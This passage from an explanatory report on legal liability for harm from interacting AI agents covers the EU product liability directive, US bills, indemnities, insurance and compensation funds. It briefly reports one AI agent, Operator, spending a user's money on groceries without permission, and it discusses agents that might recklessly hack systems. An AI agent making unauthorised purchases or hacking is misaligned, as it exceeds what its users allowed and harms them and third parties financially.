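The result can be very different if the victim is partly at fault. Suppose the acid had instead ruined €1 million worth of the deployer's own machines, and the deployer sued the other two companies in the US. Haykel explains that in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, D.C., a victim who is 1% at fault may recover nothing. Almost everywhere else, the deployer could claim €800,000 if it was 20% at fault. If it was exactly 50% at fault, ten more states would reject its claim, while most others would allow half.

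Haykel worries that developers will use these rules to shift blame onto users. In 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. The reporter had logged the agent in to his grocery account, so OpenAI could have argued that he was partly at fault. In a state where any fault by the user bars a claim, that argument could defeat his claim.

### What the EU's Product Liability Directive changes

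The EU's new directive 2024/2853, *Liability for defective products* (2024), would make the neighbour's claim easier. It extends strict liability to software, whether people install it or use it online, and to its components. Under the directive, the "manufacturer" is the maker of the product, which here means the integrator rather than the company that buys the seals.

The integrator is liable if the assistant is defective, even if a component it chose caused the defect. The developer of the reader's model is probably liable too if its component made the assistant defective. The deployer normally isn't liable under the directive unless it has substantially modified the assistant, so the neighbour would have to sue the deployer under national negligence law. Open-source software that someone supplies outside a business is exempt, but an integrator that builds it into a commercial product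 is liable for its defects.

#### Defects that arise from interaction

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. Under this rule, if the alarm in the hospital example fails after another vendor updates its risk scores, the patient could argue that the alarm's maker should have expected such updates. The vendor that changed the scores may not be liable if its own product remained safe.

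The rule also matters for agents that an orchestrator finds while it works. A maker is responsible for components it supplies, authorises or consents to, but under the directive's preamble, merely making a connection technically possible isn't consent. An integrator that supports A2A is therefore probably not liable for every agent its assistant contacts. It could still be liable for the assistant itself if the assistant foreseeably relies on dangerous answers.

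#### Evidence and presumptions

Once the neighbour has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence. It can also require them to present the evidence in a form she can understand, while protecting trade secrets. These powers cover only defendants, so if she hasn't sued the seal supplier, national law determines whether she can obtain its sales agent's logs.

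The court must also presume some facts in her favour, unless the defendant disproves them.

| What the victim shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose the required evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The product was defective |
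| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption is especially useful when several models are involved. The neighbour has to show that a defect probably caused the leak, but she doesn't have to explain how the models work. The presumption for broken safety rules can also apply when a product lacks logging functions that the law requires, so poor logs could count against the company that should have kept them.

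#### Defences

The maker of a component isn't liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by that product's maker. The reader's developer could argue that the orchestrator's request was only for a price and that the integrator should have asked for the material. If the court agreed, the neighbour's only remaining claim under the directive would be against the insolvent integrator. Joint and several liability wouldn't help her, because it applies only among liable companies.

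A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. Member states may remove this defence for particular types of products. The defence might protect the integrator if the defect came from a new kind of interaction, but probably not if it came from a missing field, which an ordinary joint test could reveal.

An integrator remains liable for defects in later updates within its control, including updates it authorises another company to supply. If the reader's developer releases a new model version that breaks the handoff, the neighbour could still sue the integrator.

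#### Losses the directive leaves out

Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, which covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data. It excludes property used only for business and data used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't create liability by themselves.

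It therefore wouldn't compensate the deployer for €1 million of useless seals. It also wouldn't help a buyer who paid too much because pricing agents colluded, or an applicant whom the screening tool wrongly rejected. They would have to rely on contract, competition, discrimination or negligence law.

#### When it applies

The directive's original text covered products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still gives that date. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it to "after 8 December", so products put on the market on 9 December are covered too. Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

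If the integrator put its assistant on the market in November 2026, the EU's 1985 rules still apply to it. A later update could change that, because a substantial modification can make old software count as a new product. Victims generally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Their claims usually expire ten years after the product reached the market.

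### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of duty had influenced the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal on 11 February 2025, according to Lexis+'s *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the EU Product Liability Directive)*.

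Recent incidents have led some members of the European Parliament to call for new liability rules. In the podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed one of them, Brando Benifei, about the gaps that the withdrawal left. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said in the same podcast that Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss were among those concerned about harm from AI companies' experiments. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen has argued that the AI Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents.

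The Commission can fine a developer under the AI Act, but the fine doesn't compensate the victim. A company such as Hugging Face also can't claim under the new product liability rules. Reviving the withdrawn proposal for an AI Liability Directive could make it easier to prove fault in such cases, but it would do little for victims of harm with diffuse causes, where there may be no fault to prove.

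### Liability bills in the United States

#### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* is the most detailed of the American proposals. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The bill would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express promises, and strictly liable for products with unreasonably dangerous defects. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who designs, codes or produces an AI system, so it probably covers both the integrator and the reader model's developer. Unlike the EU directive, the bill counts financial injury as harm. But the only plaintiffs it lists are attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals, so a company with a €1 million purchasing loss might have no claim.

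A deployer would be liable in its own right only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, the court would dismiss the claim against the deployer if a solvent developer was part of the case. If the developer was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer might have to pay in the developer's place and then seek repayment.

These rules seem to assume that each product has one developer. In the acid case, the integrator is insolvent but the model's developer isn't. The bill doesn't make clear whether the court should dismiss the deployer or make it cover the integrator's share.

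Its rule on joint fault is also ambiguous. If a developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm, each could be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability normally makes each party liable for the whole loss. If the word "portion" limits each company to its own share, the victim could again lose whatever an insolvent company owed.

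#### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a narrower bill about hacking, Graham (2026) reported on 1 October in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The most detailed account is 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, from the Taiwanese outlet SUN MEDIA. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, and create civil and criminal liability.

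An agent's operator would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage through hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against both.

Because the two tests are separate, neither the operator nor the developer could escape liability just by blaming the other. But the tests don't specify how the two parties should divide the damages. An integrator that combined two developers' models might count as a developer, an operator or both. The bill also wouldn't apply to the acid leak, which involved no hacking.

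#### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October 2026. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

The neighbour is the kind of third party the draft is meant to help, since she had no contract with any of the companies. If developers were strictly liable, she wouldn't have to prove which of them was careless. But strict liability wouldn't by itself determine how two developers should share the cost when their models fail only in combination.

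*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that another Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws. By contrast, the AI LEAD Act lets states adopt stronger protections.

### Whether lawsuits can replace new rules

The Trump administration prefers liability to new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted by Stanciuc, told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, has made a similar argument.

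Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The main hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm is more optimistic about existing civil law. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he told a Senate hearing that courts could adapt long-established principles to AI and that the Federal Trade Commission could use its existing powers. But he also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

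Weil and Ohm may both be right about different cases. The neighbour has a fairly strong claim under existing law, because the deployer could have checked the seals before using them. Weil's warning applies more to cases where every company took reasonable care and no product was clearly defective. Combining models makes such cases more likely. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds that essential gaps remain, especially in the liability of model developers.

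Liability encourages a company to be careful only if it expects to pay. So if the administration wants to rely on lawsuits, it has a reason to support at least some of the new liability bills. Even with clearer laws, lawsuits come after the harm, and a company can't pay more than it has. Spending limits and joint tests would still be needed to prevent losses that no defendant could cover.

### Indemnities and their limits

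Companies can agree in advance who will bear a loss by using an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse another party. For example, the integrator might promise to cover any claim against the deployer that results from a fault in the assistant. A clear indemnity can avoid a long dispute about each company's share of liability, and it gives the integrator a reason to test its product.

Such a promise helps only as far as the company that made it can pay, however. In the acid case, the deployer gains nothing from the insolvent integrator's promise unless an insurer backs it. Many contracts also cap the amount that can be recovered. If the developer's contract capped its liability to the integrator at one year's fees, or €60,000, the integrator might recover only that much of a €1 million payment.

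The EU directive forbids companies to limit their liability to an injured person by contract, but they can still make agreements among themselves. For example, an integrator can waive its right to recover money from a small company that supplied a defective software component. The directive doesn't address whether a large developer could obtain the same waiver. In the US, the AI LEAD Act would make contract terms between developers and deployers unenforceable if they unreasonably limited liability.

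Indemnities also depend on a contract between the parties. The purchasing assistant's integrator has none with the company that built the supplier's sales agent, so neither has promised to reimburse the other. A marketplace could fill this gap for its own transactions by requiring every participant to accept the same rules on who bears losses.

Some proposals would go further and give developers immunity from certain claims. Haykel discusses California's SB 813, which would give certified developers a defence against some injury claims, and the federal RISE Act, which would protect developers from liability for errors when licensed professionals use their products. Both would require something in return, such as audits or public documentation. But immunity for one company leaves the victim with fewer companies to sue. If the developer in the acid case were immune, the neighbour would recover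 only €200,000 under rules that make each company pay only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the deployer might have to pay the full €1 million.

### Who should pay first

Lawmakers can make one company pay the victim and let it recover money from the others afterwards. The best company to choose depends on who can prevent the harm and who can pay.

| Who pays first | Ability to prevent harm | Ability to pay | Under diffuse causation |
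|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Can set limits and check orders, but can't change the models | Varies widely | The victim may have to sue many deployers for small amounts |
| Integrator | Can fix handoffs and test the whole product, but can't control other companies' agents | Often limited | Many products may contribute to the same harm |
| Developer | Can fix weaknesses in its model for every customer, but can't see how each product uses it | Usually the greatest | Works best if most of the agents involved use the same model |
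| Insurers or a fund | Can reward precautions through lower contributions | Good, up to a limit | A fund can pay without identifying a decisive cause |

Making the deployer pay first is simple for victims, who can usually identify the company whose activity harmed them. International nuclear agreements similarly make a plant's operator liable for accidents and require it to have insurance, so victims don't have to sue the suppliers. But there are few nuclear plants, and governments license all of them. A small company that rents a purchasing assistant might be unable to pay €1 million or buy enough insurance.

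Haykel argues that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, and that this is often the developer rather than the user. This is persuasive when a weakness appears in every product that uses a model. In the acid case, though, the cheapest precaution was probably a required field, which only the integrator could add. Making the developer pay first would also force it to cover losses from products it knows little about, and the developer would probably raise prices for safe and unsafe customers alike.

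For a failure inside one product, the integrator is usually the best company to hold liable first. The law should require the integrator to carry insurance, because it may be too small to pay damages. Joint and several liability could protect victims when the insurance isn't enough. An injured outsider should still be able to sue the deployer directly, since she may not know who built the product.

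### Insurance and compensation funds

Insurance works well when losses are rare and mostly independent. Suppose 10,000 deployers each have a 0.1% chance a year of losing €1 million. An insurer would expect ten claims a year, totaling €10 million, so it could charge each deployer about €1,000 plus a share of its own costs. It could also charge less to companies that keep good logs or test their products jointly.

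If the deployers all use the same model, their losses may not be independent. A bad update that caused a €1 million loss at one deployer in twenty would produce 500 claims totalling €500 million, which is 50 years' worth of expected claims. The insurer would need to limit how many customers depend on one model, charge more to build reserves, or share the risk with other insurers. A government might have to cover the most extreme losses, as some already do for terrorism and natural disasters.

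Insurance usually pays only if the insured company is liable, so it may not help when causation is diffuse. A no-fault compensation fund pays victims without requiring them to prove who was at fault. Haykel presents such schemes as a faster alternative to lawsuits. The US, for example, compensates people for certain vaccine injuries from a fund financed by a tax on vaccines.

A marketplace could finance a similar fund with a levy on agents' orders. A levy of 0.05% on €2 billion of annual orders would raise €1 million a year, enough to cover one loss the size of the neighbour's. The fund could charge companies more if their agents had caused incidents, so that they would still have a reason to prevent harm.

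The difficult part is deciding which losses the fund should cover. A buyer who fails to get pump seals during a shortage may have lost out to a surge of similar agents, or may have ordered too late. If the fund compensated both, it would pay for losses from ordinary competition. It would therefore be safer to start with serious injuries and with losses that clearly followed from a recognised failure, such as a faulty model update that affected many deployers.

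EU law allows member states to use existing funds or create new ones to compensate victims of defective products when nobody can be held liable or the responsible companies are insolvent. Under the directive, these funds should preferably not use public money, and countries don't have to have one. A fund could compensate the neighbour if the integrator couldn't pay, but it wouldn't cover a shortage caused by a hundred assistants that each worked as intended, because the provision applies only to damage from defective products.
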